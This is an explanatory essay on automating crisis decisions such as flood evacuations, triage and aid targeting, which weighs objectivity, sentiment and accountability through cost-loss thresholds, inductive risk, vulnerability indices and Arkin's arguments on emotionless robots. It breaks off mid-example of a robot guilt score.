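# Automated decisions and human judgement in crisis management: objectivity, sentiment and accountability

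## What it means to automate a decision in a crisis

Crisis management is the work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from events such as floods, epidemics, mass-casualty accidents and armed attacks. Much of it involves making choices quickly and with poor information, such as whom to warn, whom to treat first and when to close a port. Machines have long done parts of this work, and newer AI systems can do more of it, sometimes including making the choice. An automated decision is a choice that a rule, a statistical model or an AI system makes without a person choosing in that instance. Decision support leaves the choice to a person, who should weigh the system's output first.

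A county official may have to decide at two in the morning whether to evacuate low-lying streets, when the forecast gives some chance, well short of certainty, that the river will reach them before dawn. If the official lets people sleep, they may drown. But *Risk based decision making for evacuation in an uncertain world* (2016) points out that ordering everyone out uses up time, money and credibility. An evacuation can also kill people, as Domestic Preparedness recalls happened in Houston ahead of Hurricane Rita in 2005. If the water never comes, the order may end the official's career, a worry that Government Technology's *Pushing the button to issue a warning* treats as part of the job.

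Suppose a computer ordered an evacuation whenever the forecast passed a set level. Would its decision be more objective than the official's? Would it decide better because it felt no fear of the flood and no pity for the nursing-home residents who would have to move in the dark? If it decided wrongly, who would be accountable, given that someone had set the level months or years earlier?

The Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, one night in July 2025. A state legislative investigation concluded that county officials had in effect disregarded the warnings, the Texas Tribune (2026) reports. The county judge, who heads the county government, was away and unaware. The emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, with no delegate on watch. At 2:52 a.m. a caller from upstream told the 911 service that the river was rising. On the investigators' account, the absence of the people responsible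 for assessing the warnings was a bigger problem than poor judgement. This is an argument for a machine that can respond at any hour, but a duty roster would have met the same need, and the county's emergency plan already provided for substitutes.

### Emergencies, crises and past cases

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, distinguishes emergencies from crises. An emergency is a serious situation that needs immediate action and is of a kind that recurs often enough for professionals to prepare for it. A crisis is a severe threat to the basic values or functioning of a society or system that demands a response under deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probabilities of the outcomes, or perhaps even for listing them. For example, a river that floods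 the same streets every few winters causes emergencies, but it causes a crisis when it rises above every recorded level and destroys the bridges and the power supply.

The difference between emergencies and crises matters for any system that learns from past cases, because there are many past emergencies to learn from and few past crises. SAPEA finds that AI does best on hazards that recur often in similar settings, and that it has traditionally done badly on situations outside its training. For example, *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) tests a machine-learning substitute for a standard river-simulation program on a stretch of the Mississippi below Vicksburg. With incomplete training data, the model greatly underestimated the peak of the historic 2011 flood. It followed that flood with reasonable accuracy when the training data also included the major flood of 2008, which accounted for much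 of the improvement.

Learned systems do not necessarily fail on unprecedented events, as recent work on weather forecasting shows. Zhang and colleagues had reported that AI weather models underestimated how often records for heat, cold and wind would be broken, and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, objected that those models each issue a single forecast. Training pulls that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, which makes it too mild on days that turn out extreme. They instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Over land in 2022, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were above every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble, against 9 to 17 per cent for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical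 correction cut the physics ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 per cent, so much of that gap came from its overly narrow spread, but the AI ensembles kept their lead on broader measures of skill at extremes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that as records were broken by wider margins, the AI advantage grew for heat and shrank for wind.

This is encouraging, but only for one kind of novelty. A record temperature is a new value of a familiar quantity, so the forecaster is still answering the same question. In a crisis, the question can change overnight from how high the water will rise to which of two hospitals should get the last generator, and an archive of river levels does not help answer the second question.

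### The parts of a decision

A decision to evacuate involves four functions, according to a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) that automation researchers still use: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the flood, gauges and rain radar gather the information, and a model uses it to predict the water level at a given hour. A person or a computer compares that prediction with a threshold, the level or probability at which to act, and chooses whether to evacuate. Carrying out the evacuation means sending phone alerts, sounding sirens and dispatching buses.

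A county can automate any of these parts and leave the rest to people. It might use automatic gauges and have a forecaster work out the consequences by hand. Or software could produce the whole forecast, an official could sign off on it, and software could then send the message to every phone in the valley. In Kerr County, information was arriving and the National Weather Service was sending urgent alerts, but the process failed at the third part.

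The parts are not fully separate, though. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation not only replaces some of people's work but also changes the rest, and can add the new work of coordinating with the machine. An official who sees only a green, amber or red light is choosing among three options drawn up by the display's designer. She still formally makes the decision, but some of the power over it has moved to whoever picked the data and set the cut-offs. SAPEA adds that the classic schemes assume one operator in a stable setting. A night evacuation involves police, camp owners, bus drivers and neighbours with their own ideas, all acting at once.

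### Where the person stands

Three phrases describe how much say a person keeps over the choice.

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves. *Community HydroAgent* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a workflow for flood forecasting, built around a large language model and tested on the South Yamhill River in the United States. It stops three times for a forecaster's approval: after estimating the size of the coming flood, after choosing the settings for the river model, and after the rolling forecast, before any warning goes out.

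With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The Maeslant Barrier, a pair of floating gates 210 metres wide that protects Rotterdam from the sea, works this way. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, by the Dutch public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, the gates close automatically when the predicted water level exceeds three metres above the national datum near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. A team watches the process and can intervene by hand. Netherlands Water Partnership reported that the barrier closed without a human command during storm Pia in December 2023.

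When humans are out of the loop, nobody routinely takes part in the action. A typical example is an earthquake alarm that brakes trains. Only seconds separate the first detectable tremor from the damaging one, which is too little time for anyone to approve or veto the braking. People can still switch the system off, but not in time to affect that stop.

According to SAPEA, approval is meaningful only if the person can understand and question the advice, and supervision only if the supervisor can tell when to step in. The first two arrangements also differ in what happens when nobody responds, as Kerr County shows. If the official is absent, a system that needs approval will not start an evacuation, but one that needs only supervision will go ahead. Going ahead is the safer default for the barrier, because a needless closure delays shipping while a missed one floods a city. The choice of default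 is harder for an evacuation, because a needless one can itself kill people.

### Rules, trained models and language models

The barrier follows a fixed rule that people wrote down in advance and anyone can read. The same predicted water level always leads to the same decision. Scoring systems are similar, but they add up points for several signs, such as a patient's pulse and breathing rate, and trigger an action above a certain total. SAPEA does not count systems like these as AI unless they also learn or reason, though they can still be elaborate. CGI, which built the barrier's control system, says the system recalculates expected water levels every ten minutes using data from weather stations and buoys.

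A statistical model trained on past cases follows a rule that nobody wrote out. Engineers choose the data and the form of the model, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases. The Mississippi model and the AI weather ensembles are examples. Such models can pick up patterns that no expert has put into words, which also makes the models hard for experts to check.

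A large language model is an AI system, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions and carry out tasks such as reading a situation report or drafting a warning in several languages. It can also produce fluent but false statements, and SAPEA expects that people will need to keep checking for them. The South Yamhill workflow combines a language model with other kinds of system to produce one forecast. The language model compares the approaching storm with the five most similar past floods and narrows down the likely peak and volume. A conventional river model then does all the flow calculations, using settings selected by a fixed rule.

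The language model improved forecasts on that river. Yang and colleagues scored forecasts on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the median score over 129 floods fell from between 0.72 and 0.75 to 0.66 when they removed the language model's narrowing. On the semi-arid Mission River, however, the same configuration misestimated peak flow in all eight floods.

### Four meanings of "objective"

People who call a machine more objective than an official may mean any of four things. The first is accuracy, meaning that its predictions or choices match what turns out to be true. The second is consistency, meaning that it gives the same answer to the same case. Researchers call unwanted variation between judgements of the same case "noise". The third is impartiality between people, so that nobody counts for more without a relevant reason. The fourth is freedom from value judgements about what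 matters and how much, which data alone cannot settle.

An automated decision can be consistent and still be wrong. If a gauge reads half a metre low and is wired to a fixed rule, it will fail to trigger a warning in every flood of a certain height. Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they used the model GPT-5.4 to run their workflow ten times on unchanged inputs for each of 14 floods. For two small floods, the estimate was wrong in all ten runs. For another flood, in February 2021, the results varied between runs. Two of the ten allowed settings meant for a different class of flood, and the forecast's score dropped from 0.67 to −0.05.

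An accurate model is not necessarily impartial. An evacuation model might predict flooding well across a county as a whole but have no river gauge upstream of one caravan park. Its average score may be excellent, but its errors will affect the same families each time.

SAPEA describes two ways of ranking the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability, one based on theory and the other on statistical patterns in the data. Both used the same datasets, but many communes ranked among the most vulnerable by one method were among the least vulnerable by the other. Further measurement could not simply settle the matter, because vulnerability cannot be measured directly. An agency that uses either ranking to send aid is therefore making a value judgement about what counts as vulnerability. The three-metre threshold at Rotterdam is less contentious, but it also reflects a judgement about how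 much flood risk justifies how much disruption to a port.

### Sentiment and accountability

Sentiment here means emotion that bears on a decision, including fear, sympathy, anger and attachment. The official at two in the morning may feel several of these at once, and may want to evacuate for fear of the river but wait for fear of a humiliating false alarm. Sentiment differs from a value judgement, since someone can believe without emotion that one life outweighs any amount of lost trade, and a rule can encode that judgement. It also differs from error. Experienced emergency managers take mental shortcuts and respond to how a forecast presents its probabilities, and a calmer official might do the same. Removing emotion from a decision, which some argue would improve it, would leave the values and many of the mistakes in place.

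Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Investigators in Texas could identify two posts, establish where the people who held them were that night, and compare this with a written plan. If a program had failed to order the evacuation, investigators would have had to look at the people who chose the threshold, wrote the software, maintained the gauges and were supposed to be watching, and each of them might have acted reasonably. A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. European law tries to guard against such gaps partly by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems.

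### Who wants what

The Dutch ministry responsible for the barrier clearly supports automating that decision. According to CGI, it judged a computer safer because manual control would limit the barrier's reliability. CGI, a supplier, also puts human failure at one in every thousand decisions, but that rate can hardly apply to all decisions alike. SAPEA, whose working group was chaired by the crisis researcher Tina Comes, defends human authority over moral trade-offs. It argues that the values at stake resist formal definition, that AI cannot take part in the democratic debate that settles conflicts between them, and that AI's mandate to make such choices is doubtful. SAPEA welcomes AI for gathering and analysing information, which puts it close to Yang and colleagues, who divide the task and keep a forecaster's approval at each main step. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether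 AI should make the final choice. Defenders of the barrier's rule can reply that people did make that choice, with time to consult, when they set the threshold at three metres. Critics can answer that those people could not have known the circumstances of the particular night when the rule would apply.

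## Where value judgements enter a model

A computer that orders an evacuation whenever the forecast passes a set level still depends on the value judgements of the people who built it, even though it has no career to protect and no relatives living by the river. Those people had to decide what it should predict, which data would represent that, how to weigh its errors, where to put the threshold and how much each resident should count. Each of these choices could reasonably have been different, and sometimes the choice determines who is evacuated.

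### The target and the data

River height is easy to predict because gauges record it, but an official wants to prevent deaths, which depend on who is in the water's way. Officials using a model that predicts the number of flooded buildings would send evacuation buses to the town centre. If the model predicted deaths instead, they might send the buses to a nursing home on the edge of town, where few buildings flood but the residents cannot climb the stairs. Both models could be very accurate, but comparing their accuracy would not show which one to use, because engineers score each model against its own target.

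Value judgements also enter when someone chooses the data. Kappler (2018), in *Big crisis data*, described a platform that collected Twitter messages during disasters. Volunteers tagged the messages they found relevant, and a learning algorithm used the tags to pick out later ones. The volunteers could not tag messages from people who had no phone signal or never used Twitter. Kappler argued that such systems make some events and people visible and others invisible.

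Even with good records, an analyst must decide how many years to include, which areas to cover and which readings to throw out as anomalies. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes algorithmic decision support as a long series of such human decisions, many of them implicit. In one of Meyer's examples, twenty-nine research groups analysed the same football data to establish whether players with darker skin get more red cards. About two thirds found a significant effect and the rest did not.

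Many of these choices are technical guesses that have little to do with values. Whether a strange reading came from a broken gauge, for example, is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it any more. But the analyst still has to decide how to treat the reading, and if it was genuine, dropping it will make the worst floods look rarer than they are. The decision therefore has to take into account who would suffer from a wrong guess.

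### Two rankings of the same country

The two conflicting rankings of Burkina Faso's communes show how far such choices can change a result. *Comparing hierarchical and inductive methods reveals fundamental differences in social vulnerability rankings*, by Savelberg, Casali and colleagues, applies two standard methods to the same 22 indicators for the country's 351 communes in 2020. In INFORM, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed, users sort the indicators into groups based on a theory of vulnerability, average within each group and then average the groups, with equal weights throughout. SoVI instead derives its combinations of indicators from the data. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the combinations on which places differ most, and adds up each commune's scores on them.

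Three quarters of the communes moved by more than 100 places between the two lists. This is odd, because random shuffling would have moved only about half of them that far, yet Savelberg and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the changes, such as a reversal of the first list. The result comes from one unusually turbulent country, so it is unclear whether it would recur elsewhere.

SoVI's ten most vulnerable communes had many displaced people and a history of conflict, climate hazards and malnutrition, and they lay mostly in three regions. INFORM's ten were spread across the country, and indicators such as aid dependency and inequality accounted for their scores. An aid agency with ten convoys would have sent them to different places depending on which index it used. Agencies do use such indices. The United Nations Development Programme, for example, has mapped social vulnerability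 across 504 locations in Burkina Faso with an index that also relies on principal component analysis (UNDP, 2025).

SoVI involves value judgements even though its weights come from the data. The technique gives most weight to groups of indicators that rise and fall together from place to place, whether or not they matter much to survival. Its users must also decide whether a high score on each combination of indicators makes a commune more or less vulnerable. The original version of SoVI treated migrants as a weakness, but Savelberg and colleagues point to growing evidence that people who have survived hard journeys may be unusually resilient. INFORM's equal weights also reflect a judgement, but anyone can see what those weights are.

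Both methods also allow a good score on one indicator to make up for a bad score on another. Savelberg and colleagues ask whether access to television helps a commune cope with an influx of displaced people. Suppose two communes are scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on water and security. The first scores 0.9 and 0.1, and the second 0.5 and 0.4. The averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the second commune looks worse off and gets the aid. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.09 and 0.20, so the aid goes to the first, because its good water score no longer makes up for its poor security. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) uses ten invented countries, some with deliberately lopsided profiles, to show how choices like this change a ranking.

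Savelberg and colleagues had no ground truth to check either list against. *Ranking the wrong places* (2026) provides a rough one for Italy and Europe by comparing a published vulnerability index with the losses that provinces suffered in floods. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the index scored 0.11 in Italy and about zero in two European samples. Combining the same index's components differently raised the scores to 0.48 in Italy and to 0.33 and 0.23 in the European samples. So evidence can discredit an index once people have agreed that being vulnerable means losing more in a flood, but it cannot make them agree on that. They might object, for example, that measuring losses in euros makes one ruined villa count for more than a street of ruined shacks.

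### The cost-loss rule

A model can predict too high or too low, and its builders have to decide how bad each error is. Engineers often train forecasting models with a penalty that treats a predicted river level one metre too high and one metre too low as equally bad. But an underestimate is more dangerous for people downstream, who may not be warned in time. The builders could penalise underestimates more heavily and accept extra false alarms. Or they could train the model to produce well-calibrated probabilities, so that events given a 7 per cent chance happen about seven times in a hundred, and account for the difference in harm when they set the warning threshold. Outsiders can follow the decision more easily if it is made in the threshold.

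The usual way to set a threshold is to compare average costs. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, explains the underlying principle with a skater who is unsure of the ice: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the higher total. For the flood, let p be the probability that the water arrives, C the cost of evacuating and L the loss that an evacuation would avoid. Evacuating costs C whether or not the water comes. Waiting costs L if it comes and nothing if it does not, which averages out at p × L. Evacuation is therefore the cheaper course when p × L is greater than C, or, after dividing both sides by L, when

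p > C / L

Under the cost-loss rule, an automated system orders an evacuation when the probability of a flood exceeds the cost of evacuating divided by the loss that evacuating would prevent. Suppose that an evacuation costs 3 million euros and would save six lives if the flood came. To calculate the loss, somebody has to put a price on a life. At 5 million euros each, the six lives come to 30 million and the threshold is 3/30, or 10 per cent. At 10 million each, they come to 60 million and the threshold is 5 per cent. If the forecast gives a 7 per cent chance of flooding, the system orders an evacuation only at the higher price. A sharper forecast would make such conflicts rarer, because a probability close to zero or one falls on the same side of both thresholds, but it would not help anyone choose the price.

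The calculation can also be reversed to find the value of a life implied by a decision. With these costs, an official who evacuates on a 7 per cent forecast is acting as if a life were worth at least 7.1 million euros, and one who waits is acting as if it were worth no more than that.

The rule is crude, and the factors it omits can reverse the decision. Of every 100 evacuations on a 7 per cent forecast, about 93 are unnecessary, and residents who have already been evacuated twice for no reason may ignore the third warning. If each needless evacuation eventually leads to 0.2 deaths on average, because some people stay put the next time, it carries an extra cost, F. This cost arises only if there is no flood, so evacuating now costs C + (1 − p) × F on average, and the threshold becomes (C + F) / (L + F). That is about 13 per cent if a life is valued at 5 million euros and 8 per cent at 10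 million. Both are above the 7 per cent forecast, so the county would not evacuate at either value. Including the 0.2 estimate therefore settles a decision that had depended on the value of a life, although nobody could defend that estimate with much confidence.

Counting deaths during the evacuation, as in Houston ahead of Hurricane Rita, would raise the threshold further, while counting belongings that residents could take with them would lower it. Under the rule, a cost of 3 million euros counts the same whether all taxpayers or a few campsite owners bear it. The rule also assumes that the only options are to evacuate now or not at all. A real official could wait an hour for a better forecast, but would then have an hour less to get people out.

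In a crisis there may be no probability reliable enough to put into the formula. For such cases Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the simple version of the example, with each life valued at 5 million euros, evacuating costs at most 3 million and waiting costs at most 30 million. A computer using this rule would therefore evacuate however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy, but he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right and admitted that he could not say when. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns limits on the development of advanced AI, counts both the degree of caution and the value of a human life among the moral judgements that anyone setting a threshold has to make.

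### The argument from inductive risk

A forecaster might object that their job is to estimate the 7 per cent, and that deciding how to value lives is up to the county. Philosophers of science have debated this division of labour since at least the 1950s.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make moral judgements in the course of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is a moral matter. For example, a tester needs to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

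Replying to Rudner and others, Jeffrey argued that a batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children. If a scientist simply pronounces it safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead give both of them the same probability and let each decide. Similarly, a forecaster can report a 7 per cent chance of flooding to the county, the port and a farmer with cattle on the flood plain, who each face different costs and losses.

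Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 7 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 7 per cent, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he conceded that the objection was one of the strongest against his view.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) strengthened the argument by examining how scientists produce their data. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical had dosed rats with dioxin, a pollutant, for two years and mounted samples of their livers on slides. Pathologists read the slides of the female rats in 1978, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time, although the slides were the same. The seven experts in the 1990 reading could not agree and settled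 cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after that reading.

A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless risks exposing the public to a poison, while calling them all cancerous risks burdening industry for no reason. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but it could not here because the higher doses had left other visible damage. The officials who received the final counts could not apply their own values to the doubtful cases because the pathologists had already resolved them. A hydrologist deciding whether to trust a century-old high-water mark is in much the same position as the pathologists.

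Philosophers still disagree about how far this goes. Brian MacGillivray rejected the argument in 2019, at least for risk assessment, and defended the ideal of value-free science. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) granted that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but replied that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly on the grounds that public decisions differ from private ones. The problem also arises when people judge whether a model is good enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict how people's lives would turn out, in which the models scored poorly. Observers who wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict may cause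 society to miss out on better policies, while those who wrongly conclude the opposite may harm the people those policies should help.

Jeffrey's reply is strong for a river with a long record. Anybody can check whether floods follow 7 per cent forecasts about seven times in a hundred, and the check would expose a forecaster who had adjusted the numbers out of caution. Most crises have too few past cases for anyone to run this check, and the handling of doubtful data matters much more in them.

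Jeffrey's reply fails, however, when the system itself acts. He left the decision to the doctor and the vet, who know how bad a mistake would be. When software sounds the sirens, nobody makes that decision at the time. The software needs a threshold as well as a probability, and under the cost-loss rule the threshold is a ratio of two values. Whoever set it at 10 per cent did the doctor's part of the work in advance, perhaps without noticing.

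Jeffrey's argument is still a good reason to design systems that keep the forecast and the threshold separate, so that people can see the threshold and change it without changing the forecast. A display with only a green, amber or red light combines the two.

### Who counts for how much

The worked example gave all six lives the same monetary value, which is a value judgement. Suppose the county instead valued each remaining year of life at 100,000 euros. Six nursing-home residents with five years left each would be valued at 3 million euros in total, exactly the cost of the evacuation, so no forecast would trigger the sirens for them. Six children with seventy years left each would be valued at 42 million, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent.

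Triage categories express value judgements as rules that a medic can apply in under a minute. Under START, a protocol for mass-casualty accidents, casualties who can walk are tagged green and wait. Those who cannot walk are tagged red and go first if they breathe more than 30 times a minute, have no pulse at the wrist or cannot follow simple commands. A casualty who does not breathe even after the medic opens the airway is tagged black, and the medic moves on.

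On an ordinary day, an ambulance crew might well try to resuscitate someone whom responders would pass over in mass-casualty triage. Breathing and pulse are matters of fact, but the decision to move on reflects a judgement that saving as many people as possible matters more than doing everything for the person closest to death. An emergency department with enough staff usually treats the sickest first. Software that assigns triage colours, like the scores some hospitals drew up for rationing ventilators, applies the priorities of whoever wrote the categories.

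Sensors can add a priority that nobody intended. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, examines swarms of drones that help rescuers survey a disaster zone. Software filters, scores and ranks the information before an operator sees it. Longo warns that if rescue depends on being visible to the system, needs that are hard to measure will be overlooked. For example, a drone's camera can detect a waving arm far more easily than it can detect that a diabetic has run out of insulin.

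### Why officials turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter offers an explanation of why officials present these numbers as neutral despite the many judgements that go into them. He argues that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them and they lack the standing to defend a decision as their own judgement. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which a 1936 law allowed to build flood defences only where the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, and the Corps responded over the following decades with ever more detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers also made calculations, but they could rely more openly on discretion because they belonged to a secure elite.

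Porter's history explains why officials rely on calculation, but it does not show whether their decisions were better or worse as a result. It suggests that a rule applied to every valley makes decisions more impartial, because it is harder to favour the valley with the powerful senator. The rule also protects the official, who can point to the calculation when things go wrong. For both reasons, the evacuation computer would suit a county official who fears for his job, even if the values in its calculation were wrong.

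### Debating the weights in advance

There is still a good argument for automation, because a county can publish a model's value judgements before a crisis. Human officials also put a price on lives, as the backwards sum shows, but nobody can look up that price beforehand, and the officials probably do not know it themselves. If the county writes down 5 million euros, residents can read the figure months before any flood, find out that the next county uses 10 million, and ask why years of life do or do not count. Rudner similarly ended his paper by proposing that objectivity consists at least in being precise about the value judgements one makes. Scientists who make them intuitively, he argued, leave an essential part of their method uncontrolled.

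Some agencies already write their weights down. USAID (2015), the American aid agency, listed the weights behind its vulnerability map of Burkina Faso in a table. One food-security score, for instance, is based half on a famine-warning network's outlook and half on a count of how often officials had classed each commune as vulnerable. Anyone who thinks this gives too much weight to the network's outlook can see which number to dispute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that because thresholds are hard to set, discussion of them should begin early, while there is time to do it properly.

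This is the best argument for automating a decision with moral content, but it applies better to a fixed rule like the one at Rotterdam than to a trained model, because people can debate a threshold but cannot read a model's internal numbers as statements of value. Savelberg and colleagues class SoVI as a black box for much the same reason. Publishing weights does not guarantee a debate either. INFORM's weights are public, but they are a global standard, and Savelberg and colleagues recommend involving local authorities and communities because neither index gives them a say. A written threshold can also tempt people to adjust the estimate instead, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* counts as a drawback. For example, a mayor who dreads evacuating might leave the 10 per cent threshold alone and press the forecaster for a lower estimate.

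SAPEA, by contrast, argues in its review that people should not leave moral trade-offs to AI, because the values involved are hard to define formally and AI cannot take part in the democratic debate over them. SAPEA doubts that AI has a mandate even to support such choices. It also raises the possibility of moral deskilling, in which people who routinely leave hard choices to language models lose the ability to make them. Tina Comes, who chaired the review group, also helped compare the two Burkina Faso rankings. An agency could easily have used either ranking to direct its convoys without noticing the value judgement it contained.

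SAPEA's objection is most persuasive against a system that would work out the trade-off itself during the emergency, such as a language model weighing the nursing home against the campsite. It has less force against a threshold that a council has debated and voted on, because the software then only applies a decision already made democratically. The difficulty of formalising a value is also a weaker objection than it looks. The official must decide yes or no by dawn in any case, and that decision implies a particular trade-off whether or not anyone writes it down.

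SAPEA's own proposals leave room for making decisions in advance. It suggests, based on research into human control of AI, that people define a "moral operational design domain", meaning the situations in which a system may act and those in which it morally should not. A county could do this when it sets its threshold. The figures of 3 million euros and six lives are based on open roads and a shelter with power, so both are wrong if the bridge is down. In that case, the rule could require the computer to stop and call the duty officer. This would not work if no duty officer was awake to take the call, as was the case in Kerr County.

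## The argument that removing sentiment improves decisions

A flood threshold that a council sets in spring is still the same on a November night when everyone near the river is frightened. An official's private threshold may not be. Advocates of automation have built an argument on this difference, in war and in humanitarian aid. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Emotion shifts people's decisions in a crisis for reasons unrelated to what matters in them.
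2. Automated systems are free of such shifts.
3. Taking the emotion away loses nothing of value.
4. Therefore outcomes improve when automated systems decide.

The conclusion also depends on the system being about as competent as the person in other respects, because a method free of fear and pity, such as a coin toss, can still produce bad decisions.

### Robots without fear or anger

The most developed version of this argument concerns war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The US Army funded the research. Arkin points out that engineers can design robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment", so that anger and frustration do not affect their decisions. A robot also has no need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether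 the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first for fear of dying, whereas an army can accept losing a machine that waits to find out. Arkin's other reasons, such as better sensors and faster handling of information, have little to do with emotion.

His evidence for the first premise includes a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About one in ten admitted hitting or kicking a civilian or needlessly damaging Iraqi property. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians, and violations were more common among those who had lost a member of their team. The link with anger is only a correlation, though, and mistreatment was also more common among troops who had seen heavy combat, so combat may explain part of it. When asked, one marine in three and more than one soldier in four did not confirm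 that their superiors had clearly ruled out mistreating civilians. That is a failure of command, and an army could repeat it when giving orders to a robot.

In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). But he expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow kinds of situation, "not soon and not easily", and wants them to work alongside human troops. He also supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and holds that a human must always bear responsibility.

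### Empathy as a spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues specifically against empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels. In a talk about his book *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight. People help whoever it falls on, but it tends to fall on those who are attractive or similar to themselves, and it is insensitive to the number of people affected.

Bloom describes a dying girl who is low on the waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain. Most people leave the list as it is, but when an experimenter asks them to imagine how she feels, they become inclined to move her ahead of children in greater need. Bloom also imagines a vaccine programme that saves many children but makes one girl fatally ill. The public would probably demand an end to it, because people can share her family's grief but cannot empathise with the children who would have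 died without the vaccine. An emergency manager could face the same problem if everyone in the county knows the name of a woman who died on an evacuation bus last year but nobody can name the people whom the evacuation saved.

Bloom does not want to remove feeling altogether. He agrees with the philosopher David Hume that people need some "emotional push" to do good, and he recommends compassion, which means caring about people without sharing their pain. *empathy probably a good thing* (2017), a hostile review in Current Affairs, complains that the book's title makes a mild thesis sound shocking. The review takes that thesis to be that moral decisions should rest on reason and not on emotion, which goes further than Bloom does, since compassion is an emotion too. His case therefore supports the first premise, at least for empathy, but does little to support the third.

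### The humanitarian version

The aid organisation MOAS applies this argument to disasters in *The Dilemma of Incorporating Artificial Intelligence into Humanitarianism*, which concludes that humans are "comparatively poor decision-makers, clouded by ethics and biases", and that AI offers more reliable and objective techniques. Ethics is an odd thing to include here, because without it an aid agency would have no reason to send food to the hungriest village instead of the one nearest the warehouse. The wording may just be careless, but it shows how easily an argument for removing panic can turn into one for removing moral concern.

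MOAS also weakens its own case by admitting that AI runs on data people gathered, so it will always be prone to human error. Other humanitarians are more cautious. Annan (2026), in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, wants aid groups to use AI, but only with evidence, oversight and strict safeguards. Kapila (2026), in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, accepts that AI can make aid more efficient but denies that anyone can code it to make moral choices.

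### Emotion at the design stage

A fixed rule has no emotions, so the second premise is true when the rule is applied. But emotion can affect the people who set the rule. A council that has just lost twelve residents in a flood will probably set a lower evacuation threshold than one that has just paid for a needless evacuation. The software then applies that threshold, shaped by grief or irritation, to every flood until somebody changes it. A model trained on past evacuation orders has a similar problem because it learns from officials' choices, including any they delayed for fear of embarrassment. A language model trained on human writing may also respond to emotive wording in a situation report, which experimenters can test by changing only the wording.

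Designers have some advantage over an official who has to decide in the middle of the night. They can take time to set a threshold, consult people who lost nobody in the last flood about it, and test it against old forecasts. It is therefore reasonable to hope that the second premise holds for a carefully designed system, but it is not true of machines in general.

### A robot with a guilt score

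Arkin's own engineering does not follow the third premise. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe software that gives a simulated armed robot a number representing guilt. If an attack does more damage than the software predicted, the number goes up. As it passes set levels, the software disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. The number cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

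In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft dropped a bomb that the software expected to harm no civilians. It killed two and badly damaged a building. The software calculated the guilt as

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

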